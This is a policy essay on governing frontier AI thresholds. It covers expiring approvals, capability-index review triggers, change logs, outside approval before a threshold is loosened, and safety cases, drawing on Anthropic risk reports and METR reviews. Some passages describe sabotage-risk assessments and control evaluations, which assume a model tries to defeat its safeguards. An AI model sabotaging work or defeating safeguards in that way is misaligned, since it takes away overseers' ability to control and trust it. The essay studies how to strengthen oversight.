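A review date obliges someone to reconsider a threshold, but the old value stays if they do nothing. California's yearly recommendations have this weakness, since the legislature can ignore them. An expiry date forces a decision. If the developer's permission expired, the developer would have a reason to cooperate in setting a new threshold, whereas it would gain by stalling the talks if only the threshold expired.

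Permission can expire when models change rather than on a fixed date. A pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 covered future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Similarly, Anthropic later promised a new report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, but it judged for itself what "clearly" meant.

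A numerical trigger would leave less room for judgement. Permission could lapse once a developer's best model gained five points on the capability index used for Mythos Preview. That gain would take almost four months on the older trend and six weeks at Mythos Preview's pace, so reviews would become more frequent as progress sped up. Gains would have to count from the last approved model, because otherwise a developer could avoid review by releasing a series of models that each gained four points.

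Regular reviews can uncover mistakes as well as outdated values. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that a review led the company to publicly change an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk to a worse one, after it found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that looks for dangerous requests. But a fault that lasts eleven months can outlast a reporting cycle of three to six months, so safeguards also need monitoring between reports.

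### Recording and approving changes

A public change log that gives reasons lets outsiders see when a company moved a threshold and judge its explanation. Anthropic's log has led to at least one improvement. Readers noticed an ambiguity in the company's definition of doubled progress, and the company clarified it in April 2026.

Even if a company keeps a log, it may never set a threshold it has deferred. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later. Anterola and colleagues note that the 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be.

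Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons is a harder case. In April 2026 the company wrote that, read literally, the threshold covered Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already", because these models gave "significant help" to people working on such weapons. It argued that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and it rewrote the threshold in May. The original wording may well have been poor, but Anthropic had already concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold when it changed the wording that suggested they had.

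One remedy is to let a developer tighten a threshold at once but require outside approval to loosen it. US drug labeling has a similar rule. The maker of a brand-name drug may strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the Food and Drug Administration, but generally needs approval first to weaken one. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 2009 when it rejected a drug company's argument that federal law had prevented the company from adding a stronger warning. No leading AI developer appears to have given an outside body a veto over loosening its thresholds.

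Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening. A workable test is to apply the old and new definitions to the same models and require approval if any model above the old threshold falls below the new one. Anthropic's revision of its biological threshold would probably have needed approval under this test, even though the new wording also extended the threshold to private teams. A developer could still hide a loosening that affects no existing model, so the comparison should include invented cases just above and below the threshold.

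The rule may make companies hesitate to adopt a strict threshold, because they can't easily undo it. Letting developers tighten a threshold temporarily would help. A developer could add safeguards for six months while it investigated, and the old threshold would return automatically unless the evidence supported the stricter one.

### Safety cases

A safety case replaces the pass mark with an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must make the argument, and someone else judges whether it holds. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to make such cases. The approach suits AI when tests saturate, because a developer can still argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even when it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause it.

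Transformer describes control evaluations as one source of evidence. Testers assume that the model will try to defeat its safeguards, devise strategies it could use, and check whether any work. When the article appeared in early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR said the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, which were still rudimentary and had no common standard.

An argument can also be weaker than its parts. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is:

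0.95<sup>5</sup> = 77%

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest a leading developer has come to safety cases with outside review. METR (2026) examined the February report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version within three weeks. METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate and recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers, as well as evidence that would show acceleration earlier. METR also expected Anthropic to update the public report.

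Outside review therefore improved the arguments, but the developer still chose what evidence to present. After the 2025 pilot, the reviewers cautioned that their methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. It helps when reviewers have access to internal data and ask for evidence that the developer did not offer. A fixed trigger could also limit the influence of the developer's arguments. For example, a model that completed The Last Ones would need stronger safeguards however persuasive its safety case was.

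The timing of the review also matters, because a safety case can hold back a model only if the developer has to wait for an outside reviewer to accept it. METR published its verdict on the research argument in May, three months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. By then, a finding that the evidence was inadequate could still change the report, but it was too late to affect the release.
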